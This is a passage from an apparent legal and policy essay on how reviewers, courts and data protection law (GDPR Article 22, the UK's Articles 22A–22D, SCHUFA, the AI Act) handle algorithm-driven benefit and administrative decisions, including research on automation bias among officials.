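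The agency would rely on *Ali* and argue that the official has no financial stake in the result, that the scheme handles a huge number of small cases, and that the claimant had a chance to explain herself. The strength of this argument depends on what the official did. An official who phoned her, asked for the mother's bank statements and explained why they were unconvincing has probably made a proper inquiry into the facts. An official who confirmed the decision after checking only that the name and date of birth matched has not made one, because the match shows who holds the account and the dispute is about who owns the money.

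Small differences in the evidence would also change what a court could do. If the claimant had sent a bank letter proving that the account belonged to a stranger with the same name, and the official had overlooked it, a judge could set the decision aside for ignoring an established fact. But if she had only her own word, and the official had given a defensible reason for doubting it, the judge would have to let the finding stand.

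Judicial review alone would probably not be enough for this claimant if the official had relied on the match. If the official had made real inquiries, the answer would be much less certain, because the European Court of Human Rights has not decided a case in which a plain fact was decisive and the internal reviewer was careful and had no financial stake.

British benefit claimants rarely need to make this argument, because they can usually appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can find the facts for itself. The argument matters where Parliament has provided no such appeal, as with homelessness decisions, or if a government proposes to replace tribunal appeals with internal review.

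Judges could also make judicial review better at dealing with facts. In judicial review, courts normally hear no live witnesses and do not order the agency to disclose documents. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, said that challenges to opaque algorithms may require disclosure of the code, expert evidence and even cross-examination of experts. He acknowledged that this would be expensive and slow. It might be worthwhile in a test case about a matching system that affects thousands of people, but hardly for one person who has lost £860.

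### Is there a decision to review?

An independent court is of little use if it holds that there is nothing to review. That risk is greater when software produces an outcome that no official has thought about, and courts in Australia and New Zealand have approached this problem differently.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about $1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest, which he asked it to waive. An official discussed the request with him, keyed some details into a template and never read the resulting letter. In that letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich paid on time. In 2016 the office agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest, and he went to court, arguing that the office had already waived the interest and could not decide the matter again.

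In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the tax office's letter to Pintarich naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that Pintarich still lost because the majority found no mental process behind the apparent decision. The official had not decided to waive anything, and wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than $75,000.

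Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that a person can make a decision without explicit thought, or make one that differs from what they intended. He was also sceptical about applying a test based on human mental processes to automated systems. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018). The Institute's commentator found the debate "practically of no help in the administration of a modern taxation system".

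Pintarich wanted the court to find that a decision had been made, because that decision would have been in his favour. But the majority's reasoning could also harm someone who receives an unfavourable output, since the agency could argue that no official had decided anything and so there was nothing to review. Some Australian Acts, including the social security one, avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's, but the risk remains where no such provision applies.

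In the New Zealand case, Allan Yorston asked the Ministry of Justice for his convictions history, a report that software compiles from the courts' case management system. The report gave the wrong conviction dates because, after each sentencing, the software replaced the date of conviction with the date of sentence. Yorston sought judicial review, but the High Court held that it had no jurisdiction because filling in the report was "wholly administrative" and "essentially mechanical", and involved no decision and no exercise of public power. Government lawyers defended that conclusion on appeal, arguing that producing a report was only an administrative act.

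The Court of Appeal of New Zealand disagreed in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026). The Ministry had adopted the software and ran it, and police and judges relied on it every day, including in sentencing. Producing the reports was an exercise of the government's executive powers and "must be amenable to review", and the Ministry had ultimate responsibility for their accuracy. The judges said that the question for a mechanical process is how far review should go, not whether it is available.

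The judges did not say how far. They dismissed Yorston's appeal because the Ministry had already corrected the errors, leaving no live dispute. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), the Supreme Court of New Zealand then refused to hear the case, also because Yorston had already achieved everything he could. It noted the Court of Appeal's view on reviewability without questioning it. The law firm Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* takes the ruling as a warning to agencies that use AI, and advises them to assume that automated outputs may be reviewable if they materially affect people's rights. That is sensible advice, although the Court of Appeal's remark is weaker authority than a ruling that decided a live dispute.

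The two cases do not directly conflict, because the courts applied different tests. The Australian majority asked whether an official had made up their mind, while the New Zealand judges asked whether public power had been exercised, which can happen without an official reaching a conclusion. The New Zealand approach suits automation much better. The Australian approach is a poor basis for accountability, because an agency could find it easier to resist review the less its officials thought about a case.

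The problem is smaller in England, where the court rules allow judicial review of an action or a failure to act as well as a decision. In Australia, a claimant whose benefit stops after a data match can usually obtain a decision by writing to ask the agency to restore the payment. If an official considers the request and refuses, the official has made a decision, although the claimant will have gone without the money in the meantime.

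### Do outside reviewers reach different results?

The discussion so far covers whether people are entitled to an outside reviewer. The evidence on whether they do better with one is harder to interpret than it looks.

British benefit claimants have for years won a larger share of their cases at a tribunal than at mandatory reconsideration, the internal review that comes first. Americans who claim disability benefits from the Social Security Administration have also done much better before a judge than at reconsideration. But these success rates include decisions that software neither made nor influenced, so they can't show whether outside reviewers are better at correcting algorithms.

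They also do not isolate the effect of independence. The American judges work for the Social Security Administration, although the law protects their independence in deciding cases. The American comparison is therefore mostly between a review of the papers and a hearing, both inside the system that pays the benefit. The British tribunal is outside the agency, but claimants there also get a hearing and, in disability cases, a panel that includes a doctor.

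Selection makes the comparison between internal reviewers and tribunals even less reliable, because people with weak cases may give up before they reach a tribunal. Imagine that 1,000 people ask for an internal review and 200 of them win. Of the 800 who lose, 200 appeal to a tribunal and 120 of those win. The internal reviewers changed 20% of the decisions they reviewed and the tribunal changed 60%, which makes the tribunal look three times as generous. But suppose that the 600 people who gave up would all have lost. If they had appealed too, the tribunal would have changed only 120 of 800 decisions, or 15%.

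We usually don't know how strong the abandoned cases were. Some people give up because they are ill or exhausted, or because they don't realise they can appeal, and many might have won. A tribunal's success rate can also understate how much it adds, if internal reviewers have already corrected the obvious mistakes and left it with the harder cases.

A tribunal may also reach a different result because the claimant brings new evidence, such as a consultant's letter that no official had seen, even though the internal reviewer made a reasonable decision on the file. The letter helps the claimant, but an internal reviewer who received it might have reached the same result as the tribunal.

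A hearing can have a similar effect. An official reading a form sees that a woman can walk 50 metres, while a tribunal can ask how long it takes her and whether she could do it again an hour later. Internal reviewers could probably close some of the gap between the two stages by phoning claimants and asking better questions. But hearings matter most in cases like Tsfayo's, where the outcome depends on whether the decision-maker believes the claimant and it also matters who employs the decision-maker.

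A low success rate can also mislead. Reviewers who have no power to change a tool's results, as was the case for assessors in Australian aged care, will overturn few of them however independent they are.

Choosing at random which cases get the extra review avoids the selection problem. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals about veterans' benefits, did this for more than a decade without setting out to run an experiment. The Board is part of the Department of Veterans Affairs, and veterans who lose at the Board can appeal to a separate court. The Board's computers picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random, and a team of full-time staff attorneys checked them. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

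Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), used the Board's records on nearly 600,000 cases to test whether this worked. Because the attorneys checked drafts chosen at random, the checked and unchecked cases should have been equally strong on average. If the checks caught errors that mattered, the court should have found fewer faults in the checked cases. But the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often their appeals succeeded.

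The most likely explanation is that the programme served to produce a good score. The Board advertised an accuracy rate of 94%, which the study found to be inaccurate, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019). David Ames, a co-author who had worked at the Board, called it "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, argued that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve. Attorneys who flagged more errors would have helped veterans but lowered the Board's published accuracy.

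This study is much stronger evidence than a comparison of success rates, but it compares decisions that had an internal check with decisions that had none, so it doesn't show whether outside attorneys would have done better. The attorneys also checked drafts before the veteran had seen them, whereas someone who reviews a benefit decision has a claimant pointing out what went wrong. And human judges rather than algorithms wrote the drafts. The study does show that trained, full-time reviewers inside an agency can look at thousands of cases and change almost nothing that matters to the people affected.

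GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that the Board was still checking its own work. Every month the Board reviewed a random sample of drafts for types of error it had defined itself. It also tracked what happened to its decisions in the appeal court, but it had not fully assessed why its most common errors kept occurring.

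## What does the data protection right to human intervention require of the reviewer?

European data protection law gives some people a right to have a human review a decision that software made about them. The right binds government agencies as well as companies. But the reviewer may be one of the agency's own staff, and the right does not apply if an official has already properly considered the person's case.

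### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, as Rijo notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, so Article 22 still applies when an official approves every score without thinking.

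Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The authorities have always treated it as a prohibition, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023, so people don't have to object first, even though the article is worded as a right "not to be subject to" these decisions. The Dutch authority has since fined Uber for breaking it, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low. Uber has appealed.

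Under Article 22, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", to express a view and to contest the decision. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, which for a benefit claim is normally the benefits agency. The phrase therefore most naturally means that someone acting for the agency looks at the case. Unlike England's homelessness regulations, Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be senior to anyone or new to the case.

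Government agencies usually act under a statute rather than relying on a contract or consent. For those decisions, Article 22 leaves the authorising law, such as Finland's law on automated decisions, to provide "suitable" safeguards, and does not list the three rights. A recital, part of the GDPR's preamble and not binding in itself, says that human intervention should be available in any case, and the Court of Justice has said that an authorising law must provide at least the three rights. A benefit claimant in the EU can therefore probably insist on human intervention, but must rely on the Court's reading of the article.

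### The British replacement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation provides safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change does not apply to earlier decisions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, so an agency that wanted to automate decisions about a disability benefit would normally need both legal authority and a recognised condition of substantial public interest.

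The new law allows more automation, but in one respect it is clearer than the EU's about the safeguards claimants get afterwards. Those in Article 22C apply to every significant decision that software makes alone, including decisions an agency makes under a statute. The agency must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller". Parliament kept the EU's phrase, so the reviewer can still be an agency employee.

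The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) is draft guidance on how to provide these safeguards, dated 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming", so the draft is apparently not yet final.

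According to the draft, human intervention must involve a review that could change the decision. The reviewer should have the authority to change it, enough training to understand the system's limits and risks, and access to all the relevant data and original facts. They should also consider any new evidence sent by the person affected. Spot checks do not count, because that person has to be able to ask for the review. The agency has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

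The ICO generally uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects organisations to do in order to comply. The draft uses "should" for the reviewer's authority, training and access to information. The ICO neither requires nor advises organisations to use a reviewer who is new to the case.

That omission is understandable, because by definition no official made the original decision, but it leaves an agency free to choose as reviewer the analyst who set the software's threshold or the official who typed in the income figure that the claimant disputes. The companion guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats neither designing a system nor entering data as meaningful human involvement. This helps claimants, because an agency cannot cite either person's work to argue that a human made the decision. But it also means that data protection law gives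 the agency no reason to exclude either of them from the review. A claimant who objected would have to rely on the common-law rule against bias.

The same guidance has a doubtful passage on what counts as a decision. The ICO says that software which only applies a rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a decision of its own. A benefits agency could argue that this also covers software which refuses everyone with savings above a legal limit. Accepting that argument would remove the right to human intervention from many ordinary benefit refusals, including mistaken ones. It would also be hard to reconcile with the ICO's examples of significant decisions, which include refusing a benefit and determining a tax bill.

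### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. Those institutions can use it to assess their arrangements. The checklist covers the reviewer's working conditions in more detail than the ICO's draft, but it is not a test of legal compliance and does not govern national agencies.

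The "4 eyes principle" is the item that comes closest to requiring a second, independent person. Under it, more than one person should independently oversee any decision that has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. This could catch mistakes that a single reviewer would miss if the second person forms a view before learning the first one's. But the principle does not require either person to be new to the case, and both can work for the institution that made the decision.

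Under a related item, the institution should have a documented way to resolve disagreements, including those between a human and a system that reports high confidence in its answer, with escalation to senior management where necessary. This is sensible when two reviewers disagree, but more worrying when a reviewer disagrees with the software, because a manager who wants the system to succeed could end up deciding who is right. Reported confidence is also a poor reason to give the software's answer special treatment, since a system can report high confidence and still be wrong about a type of case it has rarely seen.

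Several items protect reviewers from pressure at work. Their job description should state that they can override the system. They should be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. They should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while reviewing. The workload limit may matter as much as the formal power to override, because a reviewer with 200 cases to clear in a day has about two minutes for each and will find it quickest to agree with the system.

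Other items are meant to keep reviewers from trusting the system too much. Institutions should train them to recognise automation bias, rotate them between tasks, periodically test how they decide without the software, and insert deliberate errors to see whether they notice. Testing reviewers without the software is especially useful because it can show whether they are still able to judge for themselves.

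The EDPS also recommends recording every override, having independent third parties audit the system and the people who operate it, and reporting measures such as override frequency to management. If management treats overrides as staff errors, reviewers will learn to agree with the software. The ICO's draft suggests a better use of the figures, which is to treat frequent changes on review as a sign that the system may be faulty.

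None of the items requires the reviewer to be from outside the institution or to have taken no part in the original decision. Appeal mechanisms for the people affected are a separate item, under feedback, so the EDPS seems to see appeals as something an institution needs in addition to human oversight.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Agencies could avoid Article 22 fairly easily if any human step after the software's output were enough. The Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-reference company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score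 was too low.

The judges were concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation of the score, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The same could happen in government. Suppose a tax authority's software scores people for fraud risk and sends the scores to a benefits agency, which nearly always suspends payment when the score is high. Under *SCHUFA*, the score itself is probably a decision, and the tax authority would have to provide a human who can reconsider it. That is much more useful to the claimant than a review by a benefits official who can only confirm that the score was high.

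The Court did not say how often officials must follow a score before they are drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement suggests strong reliance but does not prove it. Officials who follow a score in 98 cases out of 100 may be deferring to it, or they may be checking each case carefully and finding that the score is usually right. A court would need to know what they did in individual cases to tell the difference. *SCHUFA* also concerned two separate organisations, and its reasoning has less force when one agency produces and uses the score, because that agency can explain the whole process.

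### What a human review of a match must involve

A Court of Justice ruling on airline passenger data goes into more detail about how the reviewer should work. Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger data to a national unit, which automatically compares it with police databases and preset criteria to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must individually review every match before the unit passes it on. This review is necessary because, according to figures the Court cited, at least five out of six people picked out by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches.

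In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court held that states must give the reviewing staff clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the automated process discriminated. The unit must keep records of the review, partly so that others can check whether it was lawful. The authorities that receive the result must, where appropriate, prefer the human's conclusion to the software's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to work out why such a system had flagged someone, which would also make the match harder to challenge in court.

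An official who glances at a match and clicks "confirm" would not meet this standard. However, the Court did not object to the reviewers working for the unit that ran the automated check. After six months, a court or another independent authority must normally approve any disclosure of the full passenger data, and the Court held that the unit could not act as that authority. The judges evidently did not think reviewing a match required the same separation.

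The ruling interprets the passenger-data directive, not Article 22, so a benefit claimant could use it only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good where an agency matches benefit records with bank data, because there too software flags people and an official has to check whether the match means what it appears to mean.

### The AI Act and the proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply whether or not software made the decision alone. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them properly. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. But the overseer can be the same official who makes the original decision. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm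 a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

If an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not give them a right to a review, though the explanation may help them decide whether to ask for one elsewhere.

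Articles 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators provisionally agreed changes to the Act on 7 May (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026), and national governments gave final approval in late June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes postpone Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and migration. Article 86 is in a different chapter and its date does not appear to have moved, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, so people may not be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027 either.

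The European Commission has also proposed replacing the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, strongly opposes the change because it thinks the new text would normalise automated decisions in areas such as public administration. EDRi would prefer clearer requirements for meaningful human intervention.

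National governments have been cautious about changing Article 22. An April compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That matters more to banks than to benefits agencies. Article 22 is unchanged for now. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

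### A first check or a substitute for an appeal?

Human intervention can be understood either as a first check inside the agency, after which the person can still appeal, or as a substitute for an appeal. The second reading would suit a government that wanted to automate a benefit and save money on tribunals.

The substitute has some merit. The person can state their case and contest the decision, and the reviewer can change it, much as in an appeal. This review is also quick. If the software has misread a payslip, having an official correct the figure within a month is a better remedy than a tribunal hearing a year later.

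But the texts fit the first check much better. Both the EU and the UK versions place the human with the controller, which is the other party to the dispute. The GDPR separately gives people the right to complain to a data protection authority and the right to go to court, and neither right depends on the outcome of the agency's own review. Human rights law also supports this reading. If human intervention replaced the appeal in a case that depended on a simple disputed fact, the claimant could be in the same position as Tiga Tsfayo, who had nobody independent to decide whether to believe her.

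The ICO's draft guidance distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human *intervention*, which comes afterwards at the person's request. The criteria for the two are almost identical and include authority to change the outcome, suitable training and attention to the relevant data. This suggests that the law in effect provides for a person to consider each significant decision properly once, either before or after it takes effect.

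If an official refuses one woman's claim and software alone refuses another's, the first woman has already had a human consider her case and can now appeal. The second gets a human only if she asks for one. If that intervention replaced her appeal, she would get one human consideration while the first woman would get two. She would be worse off because the agency had automated her claim, which would defeat the purpose of a safeguard against automation. If the intervention is only a first check, she can still appeal afterwards and get the same two considerations as the first woman.

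A separate human check before internal review and appeal would add another stage at which ill or exhausted people might give up. Agencies could avoid this by using their existing internal review as the human intervention. British mandatory reconsideration could probably serve both purposes if the official had the authority, training and information that the ICO describes.

### Algorithm-assisted decisions

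The right to human intervention does not apply if an official was meaningfully involved in the original decision. In Canada's visa system, for example, software approves some applicants, but only officers refuse anyone. If a European agency copied this system, the people it refused would have no right to human intervention, provided the officers were meaningfully involved in the refusals.

This is reasonable if the officials really consider each case, but an outsider can't easily find out whether they do. Take the elderly man whose council used software to set his home care at ten hours a week. If the software had set the figure alone, Article 22C would entitle him to a review by someone who could raise it. In fact an official adopted the figure, and the council will say that she had the training and authority to change it. To claim the right, the man would have to show that her involvement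 was a formality. The council holds the best evidence of this, such as how long she spent on his file and how often she departs from the software's figures.

He would have some reason to be suspicious. The ICO's (2026) draft impact assessment for its new guidance refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Some agencies may honestly but wrongly believe that their decisions fall outside the rules.

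*SCHUFA* would help him a little if he lived in the EU, because he could argue that the official drew so strongly on the score that the score was the decision. The ruling is not binding in Britain because the Court gave it after the UK had left the EU. The test under the new Articles is whether there was "no meaningful human involvement", and an official who thinks about the case but gives the score too much weight would probably still count as meaningfully involved.

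He can still use the ordinary routes of review. If he argued in court that the official had fettered her discretion, he would have to prove only that she had not properly made the decision herself, not that the software had made it alone.

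## Can a reviewer who has seen the algorithm's answer judge independently of it?

A reviewer usually knows the software's result, because it is in the file and the person is complaining about it. The second official in the elderly man's case saw the figure of ten hours before she looked at anything else. Psychologists have long studied whether people who have seen a computer's answer can still reach their own view, but mostly in cockpits and hospitals rather than government offices.

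Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, explain that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An official makes an omission error by overlooking a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, the care software might have no question about falls at night, so the official never asks about them. Following wrong advice is a commission error, which the official would make by accepting ten hours if a doctor's letter in the file said that the man needs help overnight.

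People tend to trust automated systems before they have used them. They may distrust even a reliable system once they see it make mistakes, though an explanation of why it errs can restore their trust, sometimes more than it should. People rely on the computer more when they are doing several tasks at once or when its answer is hard to check, and possibly when the work is so easy that their attention drifts. A benefits reviewer may well have both a long queue of cases and a score that is hard to check.

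People can also show selective adherence, accepting advice when it fits a stereotype and overriding it when it does not. This is harder to spot than automation bias because the official sometimes disagrees with the software.

### Do officials follow the score?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands and did not find it. Participants chose which of three teachers should lose their job. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to rely on. Half of them were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that human experts had.

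Most people did not follow the score. Among 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did when it came from experts. A second experiment with 904 people gave similar results. In a third, with 1,345 civil servants, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the experts.

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence by giving the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname in half the cases. Participants of Dutch descent followed the score 12.3% of the time when that teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% of the time when the surname was Dutch. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, since it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The difference was about the same for algorithmic and human advice. The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the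 Moroccan surname.

The civil servants took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of an algorithm that used nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials wary of algorithms and of discrimination. They may also have wanted to look fair in a survey run by a government-linked panel.

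These experiments do not rule out that a score influences reviewers, because they compared an algorithm's score with a human's and had no group that decided without a score. A reviewer who deferred equally to software and to colleagues would not have appeared biased. Participants also had a written evaluation that plainly contradicted the score, whereas a reviewer may have no second assessment to compare with the software's.

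Studies of real decisions also find that officials often depart from algorithms. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which American child protection workers received a risk score while choosing which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted their investigations towards children more likely to come to harm, but did not mechanically follow the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research on call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a similar tool alongside their own judgement. The research found a 9% gap between Black and white children in how often the screeners referred a case for investigation, against 20% if they had followed the tool alone.

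Judges seem hard to sway too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed mainly American research on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss court. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, because judges often override them. Researchers know little about whether those overrides make decisions better or worse. Independence from the algorithm is not always desirable. In Kentucky, according to a study that Kazim and Tomlinson cite, judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on similar white defendants.

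Prison officials in Catalonia, by contrast, disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether inmates will reoffend. Fewer than two in ten of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials may have good reason to accept most of its ratings, since many may be low-risk, but the Dutch experiments would lead one to expect far more disagreement.

All this research concerns people making original decisions. A reviewer could find it easier or harder to judge independently. The complaint gives them a reason to look for a mistake, but they see the software's answer together with a colleague's decision to adopt it, so disagreeing means contradicting both. There is little direct evidence on how public officials review algorithmic decisions.

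### Forming a view first

The obvious remedy is for reviewers to reach their own view before they see the software's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested this with members of the public. Participants read witness statements and judged how likely a defendant was to be guilty. They also saw an assessment from a supposed AI system. In a third of the cases, that assessment was wrong and contradicted the statements.

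In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each rated the probability of guilt in three cases as high, medium or low. People in one group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then confirm or change their judgement. The other group saw the AI's assessment first. The table shows how many people were right in the case where the AI was wrong.

| Group | Own judgement | Confirming or changing the AI's assessment |
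|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 66% | 43% |
| Saw the AI first | 37% | 34% |

Judging first gave people a large advantage, but most of it disappeared once they saw the wrong answer. The remaining gap between 43% and 34% could easily be chance. Of the 74 people who had judged first, 32 were still right after seeing the AI's answer, 32 settled on "medium" and 10 agreed with the AI. The AI's error therefore led more of them to hedge than to adopt its answer. An official who must grant or refuse a benefit has no middle option, so it is hard to know which way they would decide when in similar doubt.

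The second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and clearer evidence, had a similar result. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen it. But when participants had to confirm or change the AI's assessments, about 30% of each group got all three difficult cases right.

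Hiding the software's answer may also make reviewers less accurate when that answer is correct. In the first experiment, people who saw a correct assessment before judging were right more often than those who judged alone, but this advantage did not reappear in the second.

Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In one, people predicted which defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. In the other, people made judgments about the ingredients of meals. Those who judged before seeing the advice were misled less often when it was wrong, though some still were. None of these experiments involved officials reviewing a decision about a claimant.

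It therefore seems sensible to have reviewers judge before they see the algorithm's answer, but not to rely on that alone. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should decide, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should resolve any disagreement. They cite a 2022 article by Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms, for the point that people find it harder to judge an algorithm's prediction than to make their own. If the elderly man's reviewer records fourteen hours before she opens the score and then changes her figure to ten, the file will at least show the change, and the man can ask why she made it.

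### How judicial review can reach the problem

English law has no separate ground of review for automation bias, and Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023 that the courts had not yet applied existing principles to it. A claimant has to bring the complaint under one of the ordinary grounds, each of which requires different proof.

Fettering fits best where the official had discretion and let the software decide. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because the agriculture minister objected, and the court held that he had in effect let his colleague decide. An official could defer to a score in the same way. The elderly man would have to prove that the official had a choice about his hours and treated the score as decisive. Showing that she usually follows the score would not be enough, because an agency may apply a general policy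 as long as it is willing to listen to someone with a reason for an exception. Lord Sales also points out that courts increasingly value consistency, which software can provide. The man's best evidence would be that he gave the council a reason to depart from the score and it did not respond to that reason.

A claim of unlawful delegation depends more on the wording of the statute. If Parliament has given a decision to a particular person or body, nobody else may normally make it. English courts allow officials to act in a minister's name, but Sales warns that agencies cannot assume the same rule covers software. The claimant must show who holds the power and that nobody entitled to use it really made the decision. This is easiest when software acts alone. If an official signed the decision, the claimant must prove that the official merely rubber-stamped it. Sales suggests that an agency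 can answer the claim by showing that the official exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data.

*Tameside* (1977) requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for the decision. An official who relied too heavily on a computer's prompt could breach this duty by not finding out enough about the case. The claimant would have to identify an inquiry that the official failed to make and show that no reasonable official would have gone without it. This test is demanding because agencies normally decide for themselves how much to investigate. In the bank-data example, one obvious inquiry would be to ask whose money was in the account. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) reports that a recent case suggests a more onerous duty in certain decisions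 to detain migrants.

Sales would extend the duty from the person's case to the tool, so that an agency would have to reasonably examine the risk of bias in a system before using it. That would help claimants because the agency would have to show what it had checked, and could not defend itself by saying it didn't know how its software performs.

Failing to take account of a relevant consideration is probably the easiest ground to prove. The claimant must show that the law required the official to consider something, such as the doctor's letter, and that the official did not. As Kazim and Tomlinson note, a court can decide this without asking whether automation bias caused the omission. The opposite mistake is to rely on something irrelevant, for instance by using a tool's output for a purpose the tool was not designed for. If software gives claimants a fraud score so that staff know whose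 documents to check first, an official who refuses a claim because of the score has probably made this mistake.

Apparent bias is the least promising ground of challenge, because seeing a score is not obviously worse than reading a colleague's reasons, as reviewers routinely do. A claimant would have a stronger case with evidence that the agency had given the reviewer a reason to agree with the software, such as a penalty for overriding it too often. Discrimination law deals more directly with complaints that the software treats some groups unfairly.

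The hardest cases are those where the claimant cannot point to a particular omission and has to prove that officials have come to depend on the tool, which officials rarely admit. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the evidence to come from data on many decisions, if the agency collects and publishes it.

One useful test would compare people just either side of a threshold. Suppose software labels everyone who scores 50 or more as high risk. People who score 49 and 51 should be much alike, so officials who judge each case for themselves should refuse them at similar rates. If officials refuse 20% of those who score 49 and 80% of those who score 51, the label is almost certainly causing the difference. That would be much stronger evidence of the label's influence than a high overall rate of agreement between officials and the software.

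A claimant can rarely obtain such figures alone. Sales suggests that where there are signs of a systemic fault, courts could require the agency, which has the information, to explain how the system works and what results it produces. He would also like the agency's duty to be candid with the court to begin before a claim is filed, and judges to be more willing to extend the usual three-month time limit. These are proposals in a lecture and don't bind courts.

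### The Chinook cases in Canada

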